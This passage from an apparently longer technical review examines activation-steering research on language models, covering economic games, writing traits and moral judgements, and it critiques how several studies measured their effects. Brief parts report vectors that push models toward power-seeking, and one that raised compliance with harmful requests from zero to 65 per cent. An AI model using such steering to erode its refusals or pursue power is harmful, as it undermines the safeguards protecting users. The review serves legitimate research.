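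The belief that AI really is conscious rose linearly over the whole range, rather than turning down as some other outcomes did. People said goodbye most often at moderate strength but also fairly often at the cold extreme, so the average rate did not differ between positive and negative strengths. At $\alpha = -1$, 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the model afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent at the other strengths.

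The exact position of the peak is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues fitted cubic curves, which have four coefficients, to outcomes at five strengths. A cubic can closely follow almost any five averages, and its shape between them is largely determined by the choice of formula. Outcomes were better at a strength of 0.5 than at 0 or 1, but the true maximum could be well to either side of 0.5. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to $\alpha = 0.28$. The peak might be near that value, but the comparison doesn't show that current models are already at the strength with the greatest effect on people.

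### Traits, tasks and combinations

The trial used one carefully selected vector for one trait. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering on 36 writing preferences, from bullet points to rhyme, with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used difference-in-means vectors, so their results are about steering towards users' preferences and don't show how well BiPO or RePS vectors would work. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping the average coherence rating at 75 out of 100 or above.

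Even after this tuning, some traits hardly appeared or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal and informal tone were among the most steerable on both models, while rhyme, screenplays, conditional sentences and question-and-answer form were among the least. Applying the same shift at every token can produce a formal tone, which applies to every sentence in much the same way, but it can't easily produce rhyme, which matters only at the end of a line and depends on the line before.

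Steering also changed when Subbiah and colleagues moved from the short questions used to build the vectors to summarising documents and writing emails. Many traits became weaker, and more did so in summaries than in emails, but tweet style became stronger on both models. The two settings used different judge models and rating scales, so some of this gap may come from the measurement.

Combining vectors was harder still. Steering with two at once lowered average trait expression by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with steering for each trait alone, depending on the model and the method of combination. Adding each vector at its own tuned strength often made the text incoherent, with average coherence as low as 37. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them kept coherence at 76 or more, but one trait tended to dominate. With four vectors, most methods produced no positive expression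 of the traits. For the averaging method, part of the decline occurs because, at a fixed total strength, each of four vectors is applied at half the strength of each of two. Subbiah and colleagues therefore expect the strength to need retuning whenever someone adds a trait.

Cao and colleagues had reported the opposite. Adding their wealth-seeking vector to the power-seeking one raised the power-seeking score from 2.38 to 2.67, and the wealth-seeking score was also higher than with its own vector alone. But those two traits are closely related, so each vector probably also raised the other trait's score, and adding both at full strength made the combined steering stronger. The traits someone wants in an email, such as formality, alliteration and use of the second person, may not overlap in this way.

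## Experiments with economic games

Researchers can measure a writing trait such as formality only by judging the text, but generosity can also show in what a model does. In an economic game, the model makes a decision that anyone can count, such as how many dollars to give away. Researchers can then see whether a steering vector changes the model's choices or only how it talks about them.

### The games and how unsteered models play them

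| Game | Rules | What researchers take the choice to show |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | One player receives a sum, often $100, and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. | Altruism, because a purely selfish player gives nothing |
| Ultimatum game | A proposer offers a split of the money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. | The offer: generosity mixed with fear of rejection. The lowest offer a responder accepts: readiness to pay for punishing unfairness |
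| Trust game | An investor sends some money to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return part of it. | Trust that the other player will share the gain |
| Public goods game | Each player decides how much to pay into a common account, which multiplies the payments and divides the total equally. | Cooperation, because each player earns most by paying nothing |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. | Willingness to cooperate at the risk of exploitation |

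Unsteered models give very different amounts in dictator games. People give away about 28 per cent on average. Qwen2.5 7B gave 15 per cent in Sun and Zhang's experiments, while Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4 per cent in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, tested ten open-weight models. Most offered close to half, but Gemma 3 27B always offered nothing.

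The wording of the game can matter as much as the choice of model. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 per cent when Cook and colleagues asked it to advise the dictator, the player who decides how to split the money, and about 44 per cent when they described the same game and asked it to be the dictator. When they disguised the game as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models offered nothing. A generous offer may not come from altruism. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent partly by noting that offers of around 40 to 50 per cent are commonly accepted. The chance of rejection is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, but in the version that Cook and colleagues used, the dictator kept all the money if the offer was rejected.

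They also fitted a utility function to the offers. If $p$ is the share a player offers, the function is

$$v(p) = (1-p) \;-\; a\,\max(1-2p,\,0) \;-\; b\,\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

where $a$ measures the player's dislike of having more than the other player, and $b$ the dislike of having less. (Cook and colleagues write alpha and beta.) Below an equal split, offering one more percentage point costs one point of money and narrows the gap between the players by two. Giving more is therefore worthwhile only if $a$ is greater than one half. The estimates of $a$ run from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, with one exception, Llama 4 Maverick at 0.17. The human averages that Cook and colleagues cite for the two weights are 0.42 and 0.49. By this measure most of the models dislike inequality far more than people do.

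These estimates describe unsteered models. Fitting the same function to steered answers would help determine whether steering changed the models' dislike of inequality or only made their choices more random.

### Steering a model to give more

Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector from answers to moral dilemmas, not from games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 50 dilemmas, on topics such as donating to charity or helping a colleague. Sun and Zhang collected answers to each under five instructions to put others first and five to protect one's own interests. They kept the pairs of answers in which a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the altruistic answer at least 50 points out of 100 and the other answer less than 50. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers at layer 20 of 28, averaged over all tokens of each answer.

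Adding this vector at $\alpha = 3$ while Qwen2.5 7B played the dictator game raised its average gift from $15 to $55. The new average is more than half the money, so the vector did more than activate a rule of splitting equally. The model also offered more in the ultimatum game and in an "apology game", where it has previously cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. It cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

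Sun and Zhang report no random-vector control, so their results don't rule out that any disturbance of this size raises giving. This is unlikely, because the model's reasons changed too. The word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response at $\alpha = 3$, compared with 0.02 times without steering, and a random vector would probably not produce that change.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of an activation that differ between generous and selfish play. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a learned collection. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic or word. The collection they used for Llama 3.1 8B has about 8.4 million features across 32 layers.

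Their search had four steps.

1. Run two prompts that differ in one word: "You are a generous decision maker" and "You are a selfish decision maker".
2. At each layer, subtract the activations at the last token of the prompt to get a difference $\delta$, and score every feature by the dot product of $\delta$ with the feature's direction.
3. Repeat this with eight variations, such as a different sum of money or "egoistic" in place of "selfish". Keep the features that score highly each time and always with the same sign.
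4. Select the 2,048 features with the largest average scores.

The game prompt requires a single whole number as the answer. Zhang and colleagues take the ten most probable next tokens, discard any that are not valid amounts, and average the rest, weighted by probability. The model writes no explanation, so neither the length nor the tone of an answer can affect the result.

To test whether the features influence giving, they used *activation patching*: they ran one prompt while setting selected features to the values they had under the other. Without patching, giving was 49.1 per cent under the generous prompt and 22.1 per cent under the selfish one, a gap of 27 points. Setting 328 features to their values under the selfish prompt lowered giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 points. These features fire more on benchmarks of multi-step reasoning than on benchmarks of sentiment or stereotypes.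 Patching 328 features with the opposite profile lowered giving by only 1.0 point, and patching 328 drawn from the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6. These comparisons are a useful control, although matching the number of features doesn't ensure that the patches change the activations equally.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped features by the words they make more probable. Patching features linked to words such as "zero", "split" and "equal" substantially changed how much the model gave, while patching features linked to words such as "hate" and "fun" had little effect. This model's choice seems to depend more on rules for dividing money than on anything resembling feeling.

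From 655 of these features they then built a steering vector for each layer:

$$f^{(\ell)} = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\Delta f_i$ is how much more active the feature is under the generous prompt than under the selfish one. With a neutral prompt, positive strengths moved Llama's gifts towards an equal split, and negative strengths moved them towards zero. At $\alpha = 1$, steering adds to each layer the selected part of the difference caused by changing one word in the prompt. As with the insecure-code vectors of Cao and colleagues, adding such differences at many layers has a stronger effect than the original change.

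Cook and colleagues tested whether a vector's effect depends on the story in which the game appears. Their prompt pairs contrasted "a rationally optimizing agent" with "a fair and equitable agent", always in the currency-trade version. Steering changed offers only slightly in that version, where the models offered almost nothing without steering. In the plain dictator game, the same vector moved offers considerably, towards zero with one sign and towards half with the other. Even Gemma 3 moved towards equal offers, though only at extreme strengths. Cook and colleagues report distributions of about 100 answers per strength but no averages, so one can't say whether their vector was stronger or weaker than the others.

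### Steering towards selfishness

Sun and Zhang found that negative steering made Qwen slightly more selfish down to $\alpha = -2$, but at more negative values its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games unexpectedly rose again. Its vocabulary still changed as expected. In the dictator game, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response at $\alpha = -3$, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

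Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may be different directions, so that moving away from one doesn't lead to the other. They point out that Qwen's answers without instructions resembled its answers under selfish instructions, both in their ratings and in how far the activations lay along the altruism vector.

The same observation supports a simpler explanation for the weak effect, which is that a model that gives $15 has little room to give less. Llama started at 46.4 per cent and showed the reverse pattern. The generous prompt added less than 3 points, while the selfish prompt took away 24. Each model moved most in the direction where it had room. An asymmetry between positive and negative steering is therefore weak evidence about the geometry of activations unless the unsteered model starts near the middle of the scale.

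The $0 minimum can also explain part of the rise, because random answers can only raise the average of a model that always gives nothing. If such a model starts to name random amounts between $0 and $100 in one answer out of five, its average gift rises to $10 without any increase in generosity. However, Sun and Zhang found that answers became less varied at high steering strengths, so randomness probably doesn't explain all of the rise. They also saw final choices that contradicted the preceding reasoning and a general loss of coherence. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether any vector of that length raises the average gift.

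### From one game to another

To test whether their dictator-game vector captured more than a habit tied to one prompt, Zhang and colleagues applied it, unchanged, to other games. In the trust game, Llama invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.8 per cent at $\alpha = -1$. Contributions in a public goods game also rose when $\alpha$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Four players had $20 each, and every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each player, so the contributor lost 50 cents while the group gained a dollar overall. Gifts changed in the same way when the recipient received as little as 25 cents, or as much as $4, for each dollar given up.

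The ultimatum game results cast doubt on the name "altruism" for this vector. Positive steering raised both the offers Llama made as a proposer and the lowest offer it would accept as a responder. An altruistic responder should accept lower offers, because rejecting an offer leaves the other player with nothing. The higher minimum fits a norm of equal shares better than concern for others.

A vector that merely made large numbers more probable would also produce these results, including those for the responder. In every game, Zhang and colleagues expected positive steering to make the model name a larger number. Some of the features in the vector directly promote tokens such as "0" and "50", and they come from the position just before the model names its amount.

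Zhang and colleagues checked this possibility with a placebo test. They applied the vector to three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which people often get wrong by answering too quickly. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is $2, but the correct answer is $1. Steering barely changed the answers to these questions, which require whole numbers but don't involve sharing.

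This rules out a crude push towards large numbers. It is weaker evidence against a push that affects only freely chosen numbers, because these questions have right answers and 50 is not a plausible reply. A better placebo would let the model choose any amount up to $100 with nobody else involved. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tasks, in which Llama divided $100 between a safe and a risky investment, or between today and next year. They included these tasks because social preferences may be correlated with attitudes to risk and time, not as placebos. They plot the distributions of answers but give no averages.

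Even if the vector does affect social behaviour, the trust game can't show how, since an investor may send more money out of generosity or because it expects more back. Sun and Zhang found that these motives can vary separately in Qwen. They built a second pair of vectors from prompts expressing optimistic or pessimistic expectations of other people, then asked the model to predict what the other player would do. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. Asking a steered investor how much it expects back would be a simple way to distinguish the two motives.

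### When ratings and choices disagree

In the apology game, Sun and Zhang saw the altruism rating triple at $\alpha = 5$, while the money offered rose by only half. The two scales have different units, so this alone doesn't prove that the model's words changed more than its behaviour.

The results for forgiveness are harder to explain away. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector by the same method and tested it in eight situations, most of which involved another player who had already behaved badly:

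- The model plays a trust game with someone who earlier returned nothing, with or without an apology.
- It plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with someone who has defected once.
- It can pay $5 to make a player who took $15 too much lose $15.
- It chooses between, or divides money between, a reliable partner and an unreliable one.

Positive steering raised the forgiveness rating in every game. But in the trust games, the punishment game and the choice of partner, decisions became less forgiving as the rating rose.

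The trust-game responses show how this happened. Unsteered, Qwen tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and stress what it might gain by investing. Under strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30, which the judge rated as very forgiving. Talking about forgiving someone requires bringing up what they did, and a model that dwells on a past betrayal may well invest less. The vector was built using instructions that asked for talk about repairing trust, so it could have increased such talk without making the model more willing to trust.

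GPT-4.1-mini both helped to select the answers that defined the vector and later rated the steered responses, so any bias in what it treats as forgiving language affects both the vector and the measure of its success. Differences in length could also affect its ratings. Parsed choices can mislead too, because whether a decision counts as forgiving depends on the game. For example, preferring a partner who returned a fair share in eight games out of ten to one who did so in two may only be prudence.

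### Directions that describe a situation

The vectors described so far come from prompts that tell a model how to behave. Other experimenters have derived vectors from prompts that differ in facts about the situation, then tested whether these vectors control a decision that should depend on those facts.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether language models show the realisation effect. People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper, because they might still win the money back, and less risk once the loss is realised, meaning that the money has changed hands. Walsh and Barkett first asked several models for a wager and a risk preference after gains and losses of both kinds. The models responded to the differences, but not as people do. For example, larger realised losses led to higher wagers.

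They then computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts about outcomes that were either still open or settled. The direction also separated open from settled cases in new prompts, so the model's activations contained this distinction. They scaled the direction to length 1, multiplied it by $\alpha$, and added it at the last token of prompts that asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The table compares the steered answers with unsteered answers to the same prompts.

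| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk preference |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 |
| 50 | +7.2 | +0.01 |
| 75 | +8.2 | −0.03 |
| 100 | +15.2 | −0.05 |
| 150 | +12.8 | −0.08 |

The median change was zero in every case. Wagers rose slightly whether the vector pointed towards "settled" or "open". Risk preference fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, which might reflect a small real effect, but its full range was less than a fifth of a point.

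The steering result alone doesn't establish Walsh and Barkett's conclusion that a model can represent something without using it in its decisions, because the steering may have been too weak. When they asked Gemma to classify each case as realised or on paper, strong steering with a closely related direction raised the share it called realised only from 14 to 20 per cent. This test is only a rough check, because some of the prompts contained the instruction twice. Still, a vector that hardly changes whether the model calls a loss realised can't be expected to change how it bets afterwards. The number of usable answers also stayed between 473 and 483 out of 648 at every strength from −50 to 150, which suggests that even the strongest steering had little effect on the model.

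Walsh and Barkett have better evidence that doesn't depend on steering. Within matched pairs of prompts, differences along the direction were essentially uncorrelated with differences in the wager (0.07) or in risk preference (0.00). Across all prompts, the direction was clearly associated with wagers, but the association disappeared once they controlled for features such as the amount at stake and the setting. A direction can thus predict behaviour merely because both vary with the type of prompt.

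In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) applied a similar idea to the dictator game. Ma randomly varied the gender and age of the character Llama 3.1 8B played, whether the game was framed as giving or taking, and whether the players would meet afterwards. For each variable, Ma averaged the activations for each value and subtracted the averages to get a vector. Ma then removed from the gender vector whatever it shared with the other vectors, and projected the remainder onto a decision vector, the average activation when Llama gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing.

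Ma injected this projection at 31 layers and 61 strengths, ran 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations, and measured how strongly a female persona predicted giving anything at all. The association was statistically significant in 320 combinations, and positive in 315 of those. It was usually positive even when the vector pointed away from "female", and it had almost no correlation with injection strength. Ma nevertheless counts the significant cases as successful manipulations, from which a researcher could pick one with the desired effect size.

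The figures look more like the result of steering that had no effect. In the unsteered games, the coefficient for a female persona was already 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. If the true coefficient were 0.18 for every combination of layer and strength, about 17 per cent of the combinations would reach significance by chance with samples of this size, nearly all of them with a positive sign. Ma found that 16.9 per cent did. The number of games with logically correct answers had a standard deviation of 15.3 across combinations, close to the 15.4 expected from repeating one unchanged experiment.

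There are good reasons to expect this vector to have little effect. Ma's own measurements show that the gender vector has only a tiny component along the decision vector. The injection was also the same for male and female characters, so even if it made both more generous, it would not obviously change the difference between them.

In both null results, the prompt stated a fact, either that a loss was settled or that a character was a woman, which would change the model's choice only if the model connected the fact to the choice. The unsteered models made this connection weakly or in an unexpected way, so there was little for a vector to amplify. By contrast, a prompt such as "You are a selfish decision maker" already describes the behaviour the experimenter wants, so the vector only has to reproduce it.

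### Vectors from prompts, not from training

All the fixed vectors in these experiments come from contrasting prompts, not from a fine-tuned model's activation differences or from training on preference pairs. The experiments therefore show that a fixed shift can change how much a model gives, but they do not show that fine-tuning a model to be generous works this way. A vector built from the words "generous" and "selfish" may act much like a hidden instruction added to the prompt. Training could lead a model to give the same amounts in another way, just as training on secure code weakened a model's refusals without leaving an average shift that reproduced the effect.

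A direct test would start by fine-tuning a model to play generously. The experimenter would then average the activation differences between the fine-tuned and original models, add that average to the original model's activations at $\alpha = 1$, and compare how much the steered and fine-tuned models give. Repeating the comparison in new games would show whether the effect of steering generalizes as far as that of fine-tuning.

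The closest experiment here that uses training tests MetaSteer, a method by Jafari and colleagues that uses DPO to change attention matrices rather than a fixed vector. Its training data contained no games. Jafari and colleagues steered six models towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, and the models played as dictator, proposer and responder, 200 times for each emotion. They tested whether gifts, offers and acceptance rates moved in the same direction as they do in people with that emotion. Each of the 15 combinations of emotion and role earned two points for agreement and one for an ambiguous change, for a maximum of 30.

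| Model | MetaSteer | Reference method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17 | 16 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17 | 16 |

MetaSteer beat the reference method, which comes from earlier work on emotions in games, on five of the six models. But guessing "up" or "down" at random would score 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so most of these scores are close to chance. The average of 17.8 suggests some agreement with human emotional responses, though mainly because of two models. The score also doesn't measure the size of each change, so a model whose gifts rise by one dollar gets the same score as one whose gifts triple.

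## Experiments on moral judgements and stated preferences

The effects of steering are harder to interpret in moral judgements than in economic games, where researchers can at least tell from the sum of money whether the decision changed. A model steered towards utilitarianism might reason from consequences, but it might also just break rules more readily, talk more about ethics or use the word "utilitarian". In several experiments, adding a vector changed a model's verdicts and preferences. In a test from October 2026, vectors for two rival ethical theories had much the same effect.

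### Sensitivity to context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. GPT-4o rewrote each dilemma in up to three ways. The consequentialist version spells out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, the emotional one vividly describes the victims' suffering, and the relational one turns strangers into family or friends. The study measured how much each rewrite changed the probability that the tested model picks the rule-breaking action.

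Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models reacted most to consequences, while the 132 people who answered 20 of the dilemmas reacted most to relationships.

For steering, Sauter and Schirmer used Llama 3.1 8B. They built one vector for each kind of rewriting from 106 pairs of prompts:

$$v = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\big(h^{\text{rewritten}}_i - h^{\text{base}}_i\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

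Here $h_i$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $i$. The weight $w_i$ is the amount by which rewriting raised the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if rewriting lowered that probability. They added $\alpha v$ at one middle layer, rescaled the result to the activation's original length, and tested strengths $\alpha$ from −5 to 5 on 32 new scenarios. The table gives the lines they fitted to the results, in percentage points.

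| Vector | Effect of rewriting, unsteered | Change per unit of α, rewritten scenario | Change per unit of α, base scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Emotional | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Relational | 5.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

On these lines, the rewritten scenarios are 14 to 20 points above the unsteered base scenario at $\alpha = 5$ and below it at $\alpha = -5$, so negative steering more than cancelled the effect of the rewriting. At full positive strength, the vectors had more effect than system prompts that told the model to weigh the same factor heavily.

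The last column suggests that the vectors make the model break rules more often whether or not the scenario includes the added context. Each vector raised rule-breaking at least as fast in the base scenario, which lacks that context, as in the rewritten one. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that they can control contextual sensitivity, which is the gap between the two versions. But someone who deployed such a vector would add it to every prompt, and the gap would then hardly change. The weights $w_i$ make a general increase in rule-breaking likely, because they are largest for the scenarios in which the model moved furthest towards breaking the rule.

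Sauter and Schirmer report that steering lowered scores by 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics, but their detailed results include larger losses. At $\alpha = -5$, the emotional vector cut accuracy on questions of everyday morality from 70.8 to 58.6 per cent. The average for the ethics test partly hides such losses, because on two of its five parts the model stayed at about 50 per cent whatever the vector or strength. Those parts offer two answers, so the model was doing no better than guessing and its score had little room to fall.

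### A vector for choosing between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a vector behind a plainer kind of evaluation, namely which of two tasks a model would rather do. They showed Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, from maths problems to harmful requests, and let it complete one. From the choices they computed a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the task wins. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the task's prompt:

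$$\hat u = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ serve as the steering vector. On unseen tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87, and at 0.83 when whole topics were missing from its training data.

Gilg and colleagues steered the model by adding the vector at layer 23 to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. The vector was at most 6 per cent as long as an average activation. Across this range of strengths, the probability that the model chose the task with the added vector rose from about 1 to about 99 per cent, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. They chose the range after seeing results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the range's exact endpoints.

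The vector also worked when a prompt gave the model another character. Gilg and colleagues tried six, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist who enjoys causing harm. Averaged over the six, the same range of strengths moved the choice from 5 to 95 per cent. The sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the ordinary assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted them at +0.24 from the sadist's own activations. The prediction is weak, but it has the right sign, which would not happen if the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences.

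When the model played a sadist, it chose whichever task had the vector added, including harmless tasks that the character's prompt describes as disgusting. If the vector only made the model play its character more fully, steering should have favoured the harmful task every time. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might still make a task more salient rather than more attractive. The vector also affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it at all tokens, with 5 per cent of an average activation's length, raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65 per cent. Subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests, so "willingness" may describe the vector as well as "preference" does.

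On a second model, Qwen3.5 122B, the probe predicted utilities even better, at 0.94, but steering with it produced no comparable swing. As with the gains and losses that Walsh and Barkett studied, a direction can be easy to read without giving good control over behaviour. Transfer to trained characters was also mixed. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model to be a sadist, the assistant's probe barely predicted the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10). On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the original model did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into the model with LoRA.

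### Steering between ethical theories

In deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule it follows, while in utilitarianism it depends on the act's consequences for welfare. The same act is often right under both theories, but for different reasons. Ordinary lies to a friend are wrong under both, but the theories give different answers if a lie would save a life.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) found one direction in activations that separates questions framed in terms of rules from those framed in terms of consequences, and another that separates permissive from prohibitive verdicts. The two directions were almost unrelated. Steering along the first shifted judgements by more than one standard deviation. When the two framings called for opposite answers, steering corrected errors on the rule-framed questions and left answers to the consequence-framed ones unchanged. A general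 push towards "acceptable" would not produce this pattern. On new phrasings, the direction was only modestly better than methods that use only the words.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) intervened inside the layers. They looked for attention heads whose output carries information about both utilitarianism and deontology, followed by feed-forward units associated with only one. To steer towards utilitarianism, they removed the shared heads' contribution from the input of the deontological units. They measured how strongly the model favoured "utilitarianism" over "deontology" as the next word after "From a". The table gives the average percentage share for utilitarianism over 495 everyday dilemmas.

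| Model | Unsteered | Steered to utilitarianism | Steered to deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62 | 84 | 20 |
| Vicuna 7B | 81 | 61 | 15 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58 | 89 | 16 |

The intervention worked in both directions on Llama and Yi. On Vicuna, steering towards utilitarianism made the model less utilitarian than it had been.

For intermediate settings, Yuan and colleagues extracted a utilitarian and a deontological direction at each of these layers. With $a$ as the second minus the first, they replaced each activation $h$ by

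$$h' = h + \frac{t - a \cdot h}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a$$

where the number $t$ depends on the desired balance between the theories. Multiplying out gives $a \cdot h' = t$, so every activation ends up at the same point along $a$, wherever it started. On Llama, the share for utilitarianism then missed the requested one by about 2 percentage points on average. When they built the directions from prompts that simply asked for one theory or the other, the average miss was 39 points.

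These figures are impressive, but the measure records only which theory the model names. A response that applies both theories, or names one while reasoning from the other, gets the same score as one that applies only the theory it names. Yuan and colleagues also selected the feed-forward units by their alignment with the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" in the model's vocabulary, and the measure compares the probabilities of the same two words. The intervention could therefore change which theory the model names more than it changes the reasoning, although a human evaluation they ran also favoured the method.

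### The competing-target test

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tests whether a "Kantian" vector produces Kantian reasoning or ethical reasoning in general. It compares the Kantian vector with a utilitarian vector built in exactly the same way, and scores every response for both theories. Comparing the Kantian vector only with no steering or a random vector would show whether it has an effect, but not which kind of reasoning it produces, because a random vector produces neither.

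They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each of 64 moral situations, they prompted the model once for a decision and a concise explanation, and once for the same under a named theory, with a definition of the theory included. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. The vector for a theory is the average difference between the two activations at layer 20. They added it at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token.

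A judge model, Qwen3.5 27B, gave each response up to two points for using the theory's standard, up to two for applying it to the situation and up to two for basing the conclusion on it. Responses earned no points for only naming the theory. The score $Y$ is the total divided by six, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Let $q$ stand for an instruction or a vector, $t$ for the target theory and $c$ for its competitor. If $\Delta_t(q)$ is the change that $q$ makes to the score for $t$, compared with the unsteered response, then

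$$\text{selectivity}(q) = \Delta_t(q) - \Delta_c(q)$$

$$\text{specificity}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_c)$$

Selectivity compares a response's Kantian and utilitarian scores, while specificity compares the score for one theory under the two steering vectors. In one situation, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered response appealed to fairness and due process, and scored 0.83 for both theories. When told to apply Kantian deontology, the model chose the same action but argued from universal laws and from never treating people merely as means. The Kantian score rose by 0.17 to 1.00 and the utilitarian score fell by 0.83 to zero, giving a selectivity of $0.17 + 0.83 = 1.00$. With either vector, both scores stayed at 0.83, so selectivity and specificity were both zero.

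Xu and Sun report the average specificity for the two theories because one vector may be stronger than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.2 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.1. Specificity is then +0.1 for the Kantian target and −0.1 for the utilitarian one, although neither vector favours its own theory. The average is correctly zero. Average specificity also equals the average selectivity of the two vectors, since the unsteered scores cancel.

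A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so Xu and Sun ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference below 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the judge's six-point scale, would be too small to matter. A pair of vectors counts as below this threshold only if the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for its average specificity is below 1/12.

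### Instructions separate the theories, vectors do not

The table gives the results for the main pair of vectors at the highest strength in the main experiment, over 32 situations that Xu and Sun had not used to build the vectors. For instructions, the first column compares the two instructions in the same way that specificity compares the two vectors.

| Model | Instructions naming a theory | Vectors, average specificity | Vectors, upper bound | Pairs with identical responses |
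|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

All three upper bounds are far below 0.083. For Llama, the two-sided interval just excludes zero, so its vectors do differ slightly, by about a fortieth of the effect of the instructions. The last column, which is computed without a judge, gives the share of cases in which the Kantian and utilitarian vectors led to the same response word for word.

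Xu and Sun also had Claude Opus 4.6 score many of the responses. Its scores for how Kantian a response was correlated only weakly with the first judge's (0.22 to 0.34), but they led to the same classification of every pair of vectors they covered. The large effect of the instructions shows that the scores can pick up a real difference between the theories, though they may be too crude to pick up subtle ones.

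A more serious problem is that the steering in this experiment was weak. Its highest strength added between a sixth and a half of the average shift that the instruction had caused at layer 20. In Qwen, most of the identical responses were the same as the unsteered response. The vectors had no effect in those cases, so the responses would have matched even if the vectors had different effects at higher strengths. The case against the vectors therefore depends on Xu and Sun's results with stronger steering.

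### The shared part and the specific part

Any two vectors can be split into what they have in common and what separates them:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d, \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_K + v_U), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_K - v_U)$$

If the Kantian vector were (3, 1) and the utilitarian vector (3, −1), the shared part $s$ would be (3, 0) and the specific part $d$ would be (0, 1). Adding either vector moves an activation three steps in the same direction and only one step in a direction of its own. In general, for two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $\cos$, the specific part has this share of the squared length:

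$$\frac{\lVert d \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2} = \frac{1 - \cos}{2}$$

In the example, the cosine is 0.8 and the specific part's share is 10 per cent. The real vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, which gives a share of 5 to 8 per cent. The length of the specific part is the square root of that share, or about a quarter of the whole vector's length. For small pushes, the average specificity should therefore be about a quarter of what a push of the same size entirely along $d$ would give.

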